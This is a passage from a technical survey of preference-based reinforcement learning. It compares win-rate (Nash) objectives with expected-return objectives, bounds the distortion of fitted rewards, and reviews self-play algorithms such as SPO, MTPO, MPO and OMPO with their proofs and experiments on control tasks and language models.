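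Both goals in this section are special cases. If φ(x, y) = r(x) − r(y), the average is the difference between the two lotteries' expected returns, and the equilibrium policy is the one with the highest expected return. If φ(x, y) = 2P(x ≻ y) − 1, the result is the preference game with payoffs from −1 to 1. Whether the goal is to win often or to earn a high return therefore depends on the choice of φ.

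In *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (2015), Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues applied Fishburn's theory to Markov decision processes with a finite horizon. Their double oracle method solves the game for a small set of policies, adds to that set a best response to the solution, and repeats until no response can beat the solution. They tested it on a television quiz in which contestants must decide when to stop and keep their winnings.

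A follow-up by Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues (2016), *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, includes a task with the same structure as the task with three endings. The player first decides whether to throw die A, and if not, chooses between B and C. The higher roll wins. The dice have these faces:

- A has one 1 and five 4s.
- B has five 3s and one 6.
- C has three 2s and three 5s.

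Each die averages 3.5, but A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The equilibrium policy chooses A and B with probability 3/13 each and C with probability 7/13. If the payoff were the difference between the rolls, every matchup would have an expected payoff of zero.

Randomising also makes the computation easier. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* shows that an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time if the plan can randomise. Otherwise, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known.

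### Winning a race

The 2016 work also includes a simulated car race in which the goal is to win. A faster car finishes sooner but is more likely to leave the track and be eliminated. Finishing always beats elimination, and a shorter time beats a longer one.

The researchers trained one driver to win comparisons. They trained three others with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward that subtracted the finishing time, or a fixed penalty if the car was eliminated. In the last column of the table, a tie counts as half a win.

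| Driver | Eliminated | Average finishing time | Win rate of the comparison-trained driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 41% | 5.29 | |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 50.5% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 57% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 60% |

The driver trained on comparisons did at least as well as each of the others without anyone having to choose a penalty. A penalty of 10 worked almost as well, but a designer would have had to find that value by trial and error.

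If the penalty of 40 reflects how harmful elimination really is, the driver trained on that reward does better. It scores about −17.1 on average, compared with −19.5 for the driver trained on comparisons. If elimination means a serious crash, winning slightly more races does not justify a 41% chance of it.

### When users value answers differently

A population of users can cause the same problem as a random environment. Suppose X and Y are now two answers from a language model. Y is worth 3 points more than X to 60% of users and 11 points less to the rest. Y again wins about 57% of comparisons because most users prefer it, although it is worth 2.6 points less than X on average.

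A fitted reward doesn't help here. The data show only that Y usually beats X, so the fitted reward is also higher for Y. In the random environment, by contrast, the data showed which trajectories had a return of −10.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how much average utility a method can lose in this way in the worst case. In the paper's model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest achievable average utility.

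For Nash learning, the distortion is

B = (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of β by supposing that a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. That gives β ≈ 4.6 and a distortion of about 2.34.

The proof relies on the shape of the logistic function. A lead of d in utility raises the win probability above 1/2 by at most βd/4, because the curve is steepest at zero. A deficit of d lowers it by at least (σ(β) − 1/2)d, because the curve flattens as the deficit grows. Since utilities are never negative, these two facts give

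P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × u(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) × u(y).

We then average both sides over users, drawing x from the equilibrium policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. Rearranging shows that the best policy's average utility is at most B times the equilibrium policy's.

The same argument applies when the variation comes from random returns under a single reward instead of from users, once the returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example of the safe and risky policies, the rescaled expected returns are about 0.79 for X and 0.6 for Y, a ratio of 1.3. The returns span 14 points, so β becomes 14 and the bound is about 7. If the higher return always wins, β is effectively infinite and there is no guarantee.

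No method can do better than B if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose that 19% of users assign a utility of 1 to one special answer and 0 to all the others. The remaining 81% assign 0 to the special answer and 0.1 to each of the others. With β ≈ 4.6, every comparison is then almost exactly even. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with about 0.08 for any other, but it can't be identified from the comparisons. If there are many answers, a method will almost certainly choose a wrong one, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.3.

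Several comparisons from the same user could reveal the special answer, because the same people would keep choosing it. But the lower bound still applies to Nash learning, fitted rewards and any other method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other.

### The bounds for fitted rewards

Fitted rewards have weaker guarantees. The table gives the distortion of each method in three settings. In the last two, the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and its benchmark is the best policy within the same limit.

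| Setting | Nash learning | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | B | More than B, at most B² |
| KL limit | B | Can grow exponentially with β |
| KL limit, with the two answers in a pair drawn together | B | No upper bound |

With β ≈ 4.6, B² is about 5.5. A fitted reward ranks answers by their win rates against the data, so the proof has to use the inequality twice, once for the chosen answer and once for the best one.

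The exponential loss can occur when most training comparisons involve an answer that the policy can hardly ever produce. As an example, the table shows the utilities of three answers for two groups of users, again with β ≈ 4.6.

| | 96% of users | 4% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Answer 3 is clearly the best, but suppose that the reference policy almost never gives it and the KL limit prevents the trained policy from giving it much more often. The choice is then between answers 1 and 2. If nearly all the comparisons involve answer 3, the fitted reward depends on how the other two do against it. Answer 2 beats it 4.9% of the time and answer 1 beats it 4.6% of the time, so the fitted reward is higher for answer 2. Choosing answer 2 reduces average utility by a factor of about five. Answer 1 beats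 answer 2 in about 70% of direct comparisons, and Nash learning would use that information.

This example requires training data very different from the reference policy's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, so the exponential bound may have little relevance to systems trained that way.

The guarantee for Nash learning also assumes that each prompt can be treated separately and that the method can find the exact equilibrium. It relies on comparing and adding utilities across people, which some philosophers and economists reject. The distortion ratio depends on which utility counts as zero. If every answer were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no method could have a distortion above 2. A policy with high average utility may still treat a minority badly.

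The bounds for fitted rewards also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the top-ranked model could be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one by a factor of roughly β. They also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can be very sensitive to which pairs users see.

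### Choosing between win rate and expected return

Win rate is the right goal when the aim is to win, as in a race or when a company wants users to choose its product over a competitor's. It is also reasonable when no common scale exists and each person's vote should count equally, however strongly they feel. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate should be the basis for understanding all preference learning. But it points out that a game can transform the preference probabilities before using them as payoffs, and that leaving them unchanged isn't obviously the best choice.

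Expected return is the better goal when results add up over time or when rare, large losses matter, as with money or medical harm. Someone who repeatedly follows the risky policy Y will almost certainly end up worse off than someone who follows X, although Y wins most single episodes. Comparing totals over several episodes would show this. If the judge always prefers the higher total, Y wins 60% of comparisons over one episode, 36% over two and 17% over ten.

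Comparing longer stretches of behaviour can bring winning comparisons closer to earning a high return when the variation comes from chance. It doesn't help when the variation comes from lasting differences between users, because the same people lose every time. In that case, developers would need to ask how strongly people prefer one answer to another, or collect enough comparisons from each person to tell the groups apart.

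## Training one policy against itself

One way to find an equilibrium policy is to have two learning algorithms play the preference game repeatedly, each learning to win as many comparisons as it can. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, named this approach sparring. They used bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of several options has the highest payoff. In each round, both algorithms pick an option and the judge compares the two. The algorithm that picked the winner gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 0.

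Ailon and colleagues couldn't prove that sparring works. Bandit algorithms often assume that each option's average payoff stays the same, but here the payoffs change as the opponent learns, and the two algorithms might get stuck in a poor state. They turned to a more cautious method, Doubler, for a proof. In Doubler, only one side learns at a time while the other repeats choices from the learner's previous period, and each period is twice as long as the last. Sparring still did best in all 16 simulated tests. Every test had six options with a consistent order from best to worst, so the results don't show how sparring handles preference cycles.

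Dudík and colleagues used a bandit algorithm whose guarantee holds however the payoffs change. With K actions and N policies, its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(K T log N). But the algorithm must store a weight for every policy, which is impractical when there are many.

### Why the average approaches equilibrium

The proof that sparring works needs only the no-regret property, and it adapts an argument by Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. Suppose that one learner plays policies p₁ to p_T, the other plays q₁ to q_T, and neither has a total regret above R. By the definition of regret,

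max over π of Σ P(π ≻ q_t) − Σ P(p_t ≻ q_t) ≤ R,

max over π of Σ P(π ≻ p_t) − Σ P(q_t ≻ p_t) ≤ R.

In every round the two learners' win rates sum to 1, so adding the inequalities leaves T on the left with a minus sign. Let p̄ be the mixture that draws one of p₁ to p_T at random, and define q̄ in the same way. Win rates are linear in mixtures, so dividing by T gives

max over π of P(π ≻ q̄) + max over π of P(π ≻ p̄) − 1 ≤ 2R/T.

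The left side is e(q̄) + e(p̄), the duality gap of the two mixtures. As R/T shrinks to zero, both mixtures become unbeatable.

### One learner instead of two

Training two neural networks against each other is often unstable, and storing two large models takes a lot of memory. Swamy and colleagues show that the second learner is unnecessary.

Suppose two copies of the same algorithm start with the same policy. In the first round they face identical opponents, so each option has the same win rate for both copies, and both make the same update. Their policies are therefore identical at the start of the second round and, by the same reasoning, every later round. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the copies can share them. A single copy that plays against its own current policy produces the same sequence of policies, so the proof for two learners applies to it.

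Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy's duality gap is at most 2Reg(T)/T, where Reg(T) is the algorithm's regret on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. Measured on a 0-to-1 scale, the average policy's exploitability is at most a quarter of that bound.

A more direct argument is that when a learner plays itself, its regret per round equals the exploitability of its average policy. The algorithm's regret guarantee must hold even if the opponent knows its current mixture, because the opponent is playing that same mixture. Freund and Schapire's guarantee holds in this case.

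A single learner can solve some games that aren't symmetric. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) considers a game in which one player offers k answers and the other offers ℓ. Suppose each user scores every answer, possibly with some randomness, and picks the one with the highest score. If both players draw their answers from the same policy, each of the k + ℓ answers is equally likely to be the favourite, so the first player wins with probability k/(k + ℓ) whatever that policy is. A small change of policy therefore helps the first player exactly as much as the same change would help the second, so the two players make the same updates and one sequence of policies is enough.

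### Circling the equilibrium

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is a standard no-regret algorithm. After each round it multiplies the probability of every option y by a factor that grows with the option's win rate against the current policy p:

new p(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ p)).

The step size η controls how fast the policy changes.

In the task with three endings, suppose the starting policy reaches each ending a third of the time. Against it, A wins 60% of the time, B 43.3% and C 46.7%. With η = 1, the three factors are 1.822, 1.542 and 1.595, so the new probabilities are 36.7% for A, 31.1% for B and 32.2% for C. C's probability has fallen, although the equilibrium policy ends in C 57.1% of the time.

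C recovers later because it beats A, so its win rate rises as the policy ends in A more often. Once C is common, B starts to win, and once B is common, A wins again. If the steps are very small, the policy moves around a closed loop. The table shows the range of each ending's probability on the loop that passes through the starting policy.

| Ending | Lowest | Highest | Average over one circuit |
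|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6% | 55.0% | 28.6% |
| B | 2.4% | 38.5% | 14.3% |
| C | 31.2% | 80.6% | 57.1% |

The averages are exactly the equilibrium probabilities of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. An ending's probability grows when it wins more than half the time against the current policy and shrinks when it wins less. After a full circuit the probability is back where it started, so the ending must have won half the time on average. Every ending therefore wins half the time against the average policy, which makes that policy the equilibrium.

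The policy itself never reaches the equilibrium, because the product a² × b × c⁴ stays constant as the policy changes, where a, b and c are the probabilities of the three endings. The product is about 0.00046 at the start and would have to be about 0.00124 at equilibrium. It stays constant because its exponents are proportional to the equilibrium probabilities, so its logarithm changes at a rate proportional to the equilibrium policy's win rate against the current policy, minus one half. In this task that difference is always zero. The policy's exploitability rises and falls between about 0.02 and 0.12, so a run can end with a policy that is easier to beat than the one it started with. Near the equilibrium, each circuit takes about 59/η rounds.

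In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that this happens for a family of no-regret algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option, in the limit of very small steps, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. In general, the players' strategies can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium doesn't randomise. In a preference game without ties, this means there must be a Condorcet winner.

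With steps of ordinary size, the loop becomes an outward spiral: the first update above lowers the product a² × b × c⁴ by 1.8%, and each later update lowers it further. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that the algorithm moves away from such an equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability, even if the steps shrink over time. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studied players who respond to sampled actions instead of exact mixtures. With fixed step sizes, these players eventually stop randomising, so each player's strategy is as exploitable as a single option.

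The guarantee for the average policy still holds because it depends on regret, which stays low if the step size suits the planned number of rounds. With n options and T rounds, Freund and Schapire's bound on regret per round is √(2 log n / T) + log n / T. For three endings, the average policy's exploitability is at most 0.048 after 1,000 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000. Other methods change the algorithm so that the final policy converges too.

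Self-play can converge much faster when one policy is clearly the best. Swamy and colleagues prove that if a policy beats every other by a margin of at least Δ, and no margin among the others exceeds Δ, the duality gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. They present this as the case in which a reward explains the preferences, but such a reward doesn't guarantee that the margins meet this condition. For example, if three options have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0.9 and −5, the best beats the second only 52.5% of the time, while the second beats the third 99.7% of the time, so the condition fails.

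### Self-play preference optimisation

A mixture over whole policies is impractical for a task with many steps. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), replaces it with many small learners, one for each history of the episode. The trajectories that the current policy π_t produces serve as the opponent. In each round, SPO does the following:

1. It gives every trajectory a reward equal to its win rate against π_t.
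2. For each history and each action, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action and then following π_t to the end.
3. It applies a multiplicative-weights update to the action probabilities at each history.

The reward in the first step also defines a best response to π_t. SPO moves the policy only slightly towards that best response before recalculating the reward. The expected rewards in the second step are a form of Q-function, a standard tool for assigning credit to individual actions.

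In the task with three endings, training starts from the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state. As in the best-response calculation, "right" is worth 0.5, "left" 0.35 and "stop" 0.575. But "go" is worth only 0.425, the average of the values of B and C, because the policy still tosses a coin in the second state. In both states the better action is worth 0.15 more than the other, so with η = 1 its probability rises from 50% to 53.7%.

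The small learners' guarantees combine because a policy's total lead over π_t is a sum over histories. Each term is the advantage of the policy's actions at one history, weighted by how often the policy reaches that history. The opponent can't affect these weights, so they stay the same in every round, and low regret at each history gives low regret overall. With H steps and |A| actions, Swamy and colleagues prove that the duality gap after T rounds is at most

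8H√(log|A| / T),

with preferences from −1 to 1.

This argument doesn't apply to ordinary Markov games, where an opponent's changing policy also changes which states the learner reaches. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, proved that learning a best response to a fixed but unknown opponent in such a game is as hard as learning parity with noise, which researchers believe has no efficient solution. If they are right, there is no efficient general method that runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each player.

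SPO's bound is loose for long tasks. The formula requires about 111,000 rounds to guarantee exploitability of at most 0.01 in the task with three endings, where H = 2 and each state has two actions. With 1,000 steps, it requires about 28 billion. The number of histories doesn't appear in the formula, but SPO must update the policy at every history in every round, and a long episode has far too many histories for that. The guarantee covers only the mixture that draws one of the T policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

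### What the practical version gives up

The theoretical algorithm also needs exact win rates, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one comparison per round can replace them when there are finitely many policies. The learner draws two policies from its current mixture, compares them, and divides the result by the probability of the policy it drew. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and with some extra random exploration the duality gap still shrinks at about 1/√T.

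Neural network policies can be trained with a simpler method that has no proof. The policy produces a trajectory, and the judge compares it with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, which usually holds between 10 and 100. The new trajectory's reward is its win rate against the queue, divided equally among its steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest in the queue. If people are the judges, training can pause while they label a batch of pairs.

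Splitting the reward equally doesn't change which policies are best, because the shares add up to the original reward. But each action gets the same credit whether it helped or not. The reinforcement learning algorithm also estimates future reward from the current state, and this estimate can be poor when the judge's choice depends on the whole trajectory.

The queue reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it contains trajectories from slightly older policies, so the learner isn't playing exactly its current self. The queue also works only when every episode is the same task. When prompts vary, the policy has to produce at least two answers to each prompt for comparison. According to *RSPO* (2025), most self-play methods for aligning language models follow the same basic loop.

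The practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data, but the theorem doesn't cover this policy. On the loop in the table above, every individual policy is exploitable. Choosing the best one requires a measure other than each policy's win rate against itself, which is always one half.

### Experiments with cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO with simulated judges. They compared it with a method that fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons and updates it throughout training. Both methods used the same policy networks and reinforcement learning algorithms, so the main difference was the source of the reward.

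The simplest test had three options and three groups of judges. Each group cared about only one pair of options and was indifferent between the others, and the groups' combined preferences formed a cycle. The researchers varied the sizes of the groups and could calculate the exact equilibrium. Over 50 million training steps, SPO's average choices matched the equilibrium almost exactly. The reward-model method typically ended up choosing only one option.

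In theory, a policy trained on a reward model that is updated often enough could also reach the equilibrium on average, because the model's scores would keep changing with the policy. Swamy and colleagues found that more frequent updates made training unstable, while less frequent updates made the policy settle on an arbitrary option too early.

In a harder test, the policy controlled Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge compared the robot's final positions in two trajectories. A trajectory lost to one whose final position was up to 45 degrees further around the centre, so every direction lost to another. The judge also preferred positions further from the centre, up to a radius of 10. The exact equilibrium is unknown, but the task's symmetry suggests that an equilibrium policy should end in every direction equally often while staying far from the centre.

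During training, the robot's final position moved repeatedly around a circle of radius about 10, so its positions matched the expected equilibrium on average over the run. But a policy that reliably ends in one direction loses to one that ends slightly further round, so the result resembles the circling in the task with three endings. Swamy and colleagues did not train opponents to measure how exploitable the individual policies were.

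The Ant judge also doesn't quite fit the theory. In the published code, if both trajectories end beyond the distance limit, whichever is listed first gets full credit for distance. The proof requires the preferences from the two listing orders to sum to 1, but in this case they may not.

### Experiments with a known reward

The remaining tests used simulated control tasks in which the researchers knew the true reward. In the first, the judge always preferred the trajectory with the higher total reward. SPO learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster, even though this setup should favour a reward model, which can learn which states and actions are valuable. SPO used about 1 million comparisons, while the reward-model method used 2.5 million. Either amount would be expensive to collect from people. When the researchers stopped updating the reward model partway through training, the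 resulting policy did consistently worse.

SPO was less reliable when the judge made mistakes, which Swamy and colleagues simulated by flipping the result of each comparison with a fixed probability. The two methods did about equally well on some tasks, but SPO did noticeably worse on others.

The flips move every preference towards one half by the same proportion, so they don't change the equilibrium, but they make the rewards noisier. For example, if the judge is wrong 20% of the time and the queue holds 100 trajectories, a trajectory that beats 60% of the queue has an expected measured win rate of 56%, with a typical error of four percentage points. A reward model combines comparisons of many trajectories, so some of these errors cancel. Swamy and colleagues suggest that learning a model of the preferences might give SPO the same benefit, but they didn't test this.

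The last test used the judge that limits the reward in the final quarter of the episode. A policy that earns reward at a steady rate can therefore earn at most four times that limit in total. To do better, it must earn as much as possible early on and then slow down. SPO consistently earned more than four times the limit, while the reward-model method often had trouble reaching that total.

Part of that advantage comes from using a reward model that scored each state and action separately, so it couldn't easily represent a rule that applies only at the end of an episode. The preferences in this test don't form a cycle, and a reward model that scored whole trajectories could in principle represent them.

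## Assigning credit over many steps

SPO's practical version gives every action in an episode an equal share of the episode's win rate. If a teacher speaks ten times in a lesson and only one explanation goes wrong, all ten turns get the same credit. Lang and colleagues instead use a Q-function to estimate how much each action affects the chance of winning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the expected future reward after taking a given action in a given state.

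### A Q-function for comparisons

Suppose the learner follows π, the opponent follows π′, and the judge compares final states. The preference-based Q-function is

Q(s, a) is the average of P(x ≻ π′) over the final states x that the learner reaches by taking action a in state s and then following π.

P(x ≻ π′) is the win rate of x against the final states that π′ produces. The definition needs two policies because a policy can only be scored by its win rate against another policy. In the regularised game, Q also subtracts τ times the learner's expected divergence from the reference policy, summed over s and all later states.

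In the task with three endings, let both players reach each ending a third of the time, which means choosing "stop" with probability 1/3 and "left" with probability 1/2. Against this opponent A wins 60% of the time, B 43.3% and C 46.7%. The Q-values without penalties are:

| State | Action | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Stop | 0.6 |
| Start | Go | 0.45 |
| Second state | Left | 0.433 |
| Second state | Right | 0.467 |

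"Go" is worth 0.45 because the learner then turns left or right equally often. If the learner always turned right, "go" would be worth 0.467, which is still less than the value of "stop".

The learner continues from the current state, but its opponent starts from the beginning of the task, because the judge compares the learner's finished episode with one the opponent produced separately. If we placed the opponent in the second state too, it would end in B or C equally often. "Left" would then win 60% of the time and "right" 40%, so the learner would pick the worse action.

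### One update per state

Q-values describe single actions, while the aim is to improve a whole policy. A value-difference lemma connects the two. For a fixed opponent π̄, it gives the change in win rate when the learner switches from π to π′. Without penalties, the lemma is

P(π′ ≻ π̄) − P(π ≻ π̄) = the average, over episodes of π′, of Σ (π′(a | s) − π(a | s)) × Q(s, a).

The sum runs over every state s in the episode and every action a available there, and Q is calculated for π against π̄.

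For example, suppose the learner switches from the policy above to "go, then right". At the start, the average value is 0.5 and the chosen action's value is 0.45, a loss of 0.05. In the second state, the average value is 0.45 and the chosen action's value is 0.467, a gain of 0.017. The total is −0.033, which matches the fall in win rate from 50% to 46.7%.

The penalty splits up in the same way, because the divergence between two policies' trajectories equals the expected sum of their divergences at the states visited. The whole game therefore reduces to one small problem at each state. Lang and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), solves these problems with the update

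π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s)^(ητ) × π_t(a | s)^(1−ητ) × exp(η × Q_t(s, a)),

where Q_t uses the current policy π_t as both learner and opponent. The last factor favours actions that win more often. The other two keep the new policy close to a blend of the current policy and the reference policy.

If the starting and reference policies both reach each ending a third of the time, one update with η = 1 raises the probability of "stop" from 33.3% to 36.7% and that of "right" from 50% to 50.8%. The new policy ends in A 36.7% of the time, in B 31.1% and in C 32.2%. To one decimal place, these match the probabilities that multiplicative weights gave when applied directly to the endings. In later rounds, the pull toward the reference policy keeps the policy from cycling forever.

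With step sizes η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), Lang and colleagues prove that the policy at iteration t satisfies

KL(π\*‖π_t) ≤ 32HB² / (τ²(t + 1)),

where π\* is the equilibrium of the regularised game and B is a bound on the size of the Q-values. The guarantee covers the current policy, with no averaging over earlier ones.

The proof tracks the divergence between π\* and π_t. Each update multiplies this divergence by 1 − ητ and adds an error proportional to η². It also adds a term at each state that compares π_t's actions with those of π\*. These terms, weighted by how often π\* visits each state, sum to π_t's payoff against itself minus π\*'s payoff against π_t. That difference is never positive, because no policy beats π\* in the regularised game, so the proof can drop it.

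The bound shrinks steadily but starts high. In the task with three endings and τ = 0.1, it guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after about 640,000 iterations.

### Teaching and selling

For language models, MTPO generates two conversations from each prompt with the current policy, and a preference model compares them once both are finished. At each turn, a second network predicts the chance of winning. A turn gets credit to the extent that the conversation goes better than predicted.

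Lang and colleagues tested this on Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, but the teacher doesn't know which. Google's large language model Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and later judged pairs of conversations. The researchers trained much smaller T5 models, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, to play the teacher and the student.

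The baselines included a teacher with only supervised training on example conversations and several teachers trained on single turns. For the single-turn teachers, the judge compared two replies to the same conversation. In one version, it predicted which reply would lead to a better lesson. In another, the researchers continued the conversation from each reply and the judge compared the results. Another baseline fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to complete conversations, then used the same optimisation method as MTPO.

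The table shows win rates for a version of MTPO that plays against a blend of its current policy and the reference policy, with Gemini Ultra as the judge. The single-turn teacher in the table learned from predicted effects.

| Opponent | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 91% | 96% |
| Reward from single turns | 72% | 93–95% |
| Reward from whole conversations | 71% | 86% |

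The range appears because the two published figures for that matchup don't quite add up to 100%.

A smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, compared all the methods for the 770-million-parameter model. Every method that learned from whole conversations beat every single-turn method, though the lowest win rate was only 55%. The blended version of MTPO beat the plain one 56% of the time. Lang and colleagues suspect that the plain version's two conversations tend to become too similar for a comparison to be informative.

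These results measure agreement with an AI judge's idea of good teaching, and no human students took part. The researchers also did not train new opponents against the final teachers, so the teachers' exploitability is unknown.

In the second task, Car Dealer, a model tries to sell a car for as much as possible. The sale price is a known reward, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the prices from two conversations into a preference. MTPO averaged 57.1 with direct access to these preferences, slightly below the 58.4 of ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the price. When both learned from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO scored 58.6 and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model scored 53.2, even though the reward model's assumptions were exactly right. Lang and colleagues suggest that the preference model may generalise better to conversations unlike those in the data.

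### Preferences at every step

Wu and colleagues give the learner more feedback by having the judge compare the two players at each step, with the results added up over the episode. Their Q-function therefore depends on both players' states and actions. It satisfies a pairwise version of the Bellman equation, the standard rule that splits a long-term value into the next reward and everything after it:

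Q_h(s, a, s′, a′) = P((s, a) ≻ (s′, a′)) + the expected value of V_{h+1}(t, t′).

Here t and t′ are the players' next states, and V_{h+1} averages Q_{h+1} over the actions both players might take there. In the earlier example, the conversation is certain to win the comparisons after its first two turns and lose the one after its third, so its Q-value is 2 at the first turn, 1 at the second and 0 at the third.

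In Wu and colleagues' first algorithm, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), the opponent starts from the same prompt, as in MTPO. MPO averages this Q-function over the states and actions that the opponent might have reached by step h, then multiplies each action's probability by exp(β × average Q), where β is the step size. This is the multiplicative-weights update again, with no pull towards a reference policy, so the guarantee covers an average of the policies played.

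The second algorithm, OMPO (the first O stands for "optimistic"), works with occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. The occupancy d_h(s, a) is the probability of reaching state s at step h and taking action a there. The policy that reaches each ending a third of the time has an occupancy of 1/3 for "stop", 2/3 for "go", and 1/3 each for "left" and "right". The occupancies of "left" and "right" must add up to that of "go", because "go" is the only way into the second state. In general, the flow into each state must equal the flow out of it. Dividing an action's occupancy by the total for its state recovers the policy, so "left" has probability (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2.

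Occupancy measures are useful because each player's payoff is linear in its own occupancy measure when the opponent's policy is fixed. Averaging a player's occupancy measures therefore averages its payoffs, which is not generally true of averaging its action probabilities. Occupancy measures also let each player choose actions based only on its own state.

Let r_t(s, a) be the win probability of taking a in s against the current policy's typical state and action at the same step. OMPO chooses the new occupancy measure to maximise

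β × Σ d(s, a) × (2r_t(s, a) − r_{t−1}(s, a)) − D(d, d_t),

where D is a measure of distance that keeps the new occupancy measure d close to the current one, d_t. The expression 2r_t − r_{t−1} is the latest win rate plus its most recent change. OMPO is optimistic in the sense that it bets on the change continuing.

We can see the effect by treating the task with three endings as a single choice. After the first multiplicative-weights update, A's win rate falls from 60% to 59.2%, but OMPO updates as though the rate had already fallen to 58.4%. C's win rate rises from 46.7% to 47.5%, and OMPO uses 48.2%. OMPO therefore starts shifting towards C earlier than multiplicative weights would.

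MPO needs on the order of 1/ε² policy updates to get within ε of equilibrium, and OMPO needs on the order of 1/ε. With two steps, two actions at each and ε = 0.01, the theorems give about 1.8 million updates for MPO and a few thousand for OMPO. Wu and colleagues also tested both on ten randomly generated grid tasks where they could calculate everything exactly. OMPO reached very low exploitability after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

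### Conversation and mathematics results

Wu and colleagues used simpler versions of the algorithm on language models than in the theory. At each turn, the model writes five replies to the same conversation so far, and a preference model compares them. The opponent therefore no longer starts afresh. To save computation, the main conversation experiment also replaces the long-term Q-value with the result of the immediate comparison, so the algorithm doesn't look ahead.

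The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct and the test was MT-bench-101, a set of conversations covering 13 skills. GPT-4o mini rated each turn from 1 to 10. The baselines were SPPO, a self-play method designed for single answers, and two forms of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard one and Step-DPO. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without fitting a separate reward model. Standard DPO and SPPO learned from comparisons of complete conversations, while Step-DPO, MPO and OMPO compared replies turn by turn.

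| Method | Average score after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.22 |
| DPO | 5.39 |
| Step-DPO | 6.44 |
| SPPO | 6.58 |
| MPO | 6.73 |
| OMPO | 6.78 |

OMPO's lead over MPO is small. Three rounds of training are also far too few to test the difference in convergence rates.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 10,800 math problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.3% with MPO and to 87.8% with OMPO. On the harder MATH set, it rose from 55.4% to 57.9% with both. A published Step-DPO model, trained with GPT-4's help in finding the first wrong step, scored 86.8% on GSM8K and 58.4% on MATH. MPO and OMPO came close to these scores using only a preference model that, in this experiment, compared finished solutions, so their gains are not evidence for step-by-step feedback.

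### When to judge a step

Lang and colleagues' objection to judging single turns applies to selling as well as to chatbots that ask for more details. A seller may open with a very high price as part of a strategy that ends in a better sale, even though that price may seem like a mistake when judged on its own.

Wu and colleagues reply that a verdict on the whole episode can be just as misleading about a particular step. If a user asks three unrelated questions, the quality of the second and third answers is unrelated to the quality of the first and only adds noise to its training signal. A mathematical solution can also contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. A judge who looks only at the final answer would rate it equal to a solution with no mistakes, and the learner would get no signal that the step was wrong.

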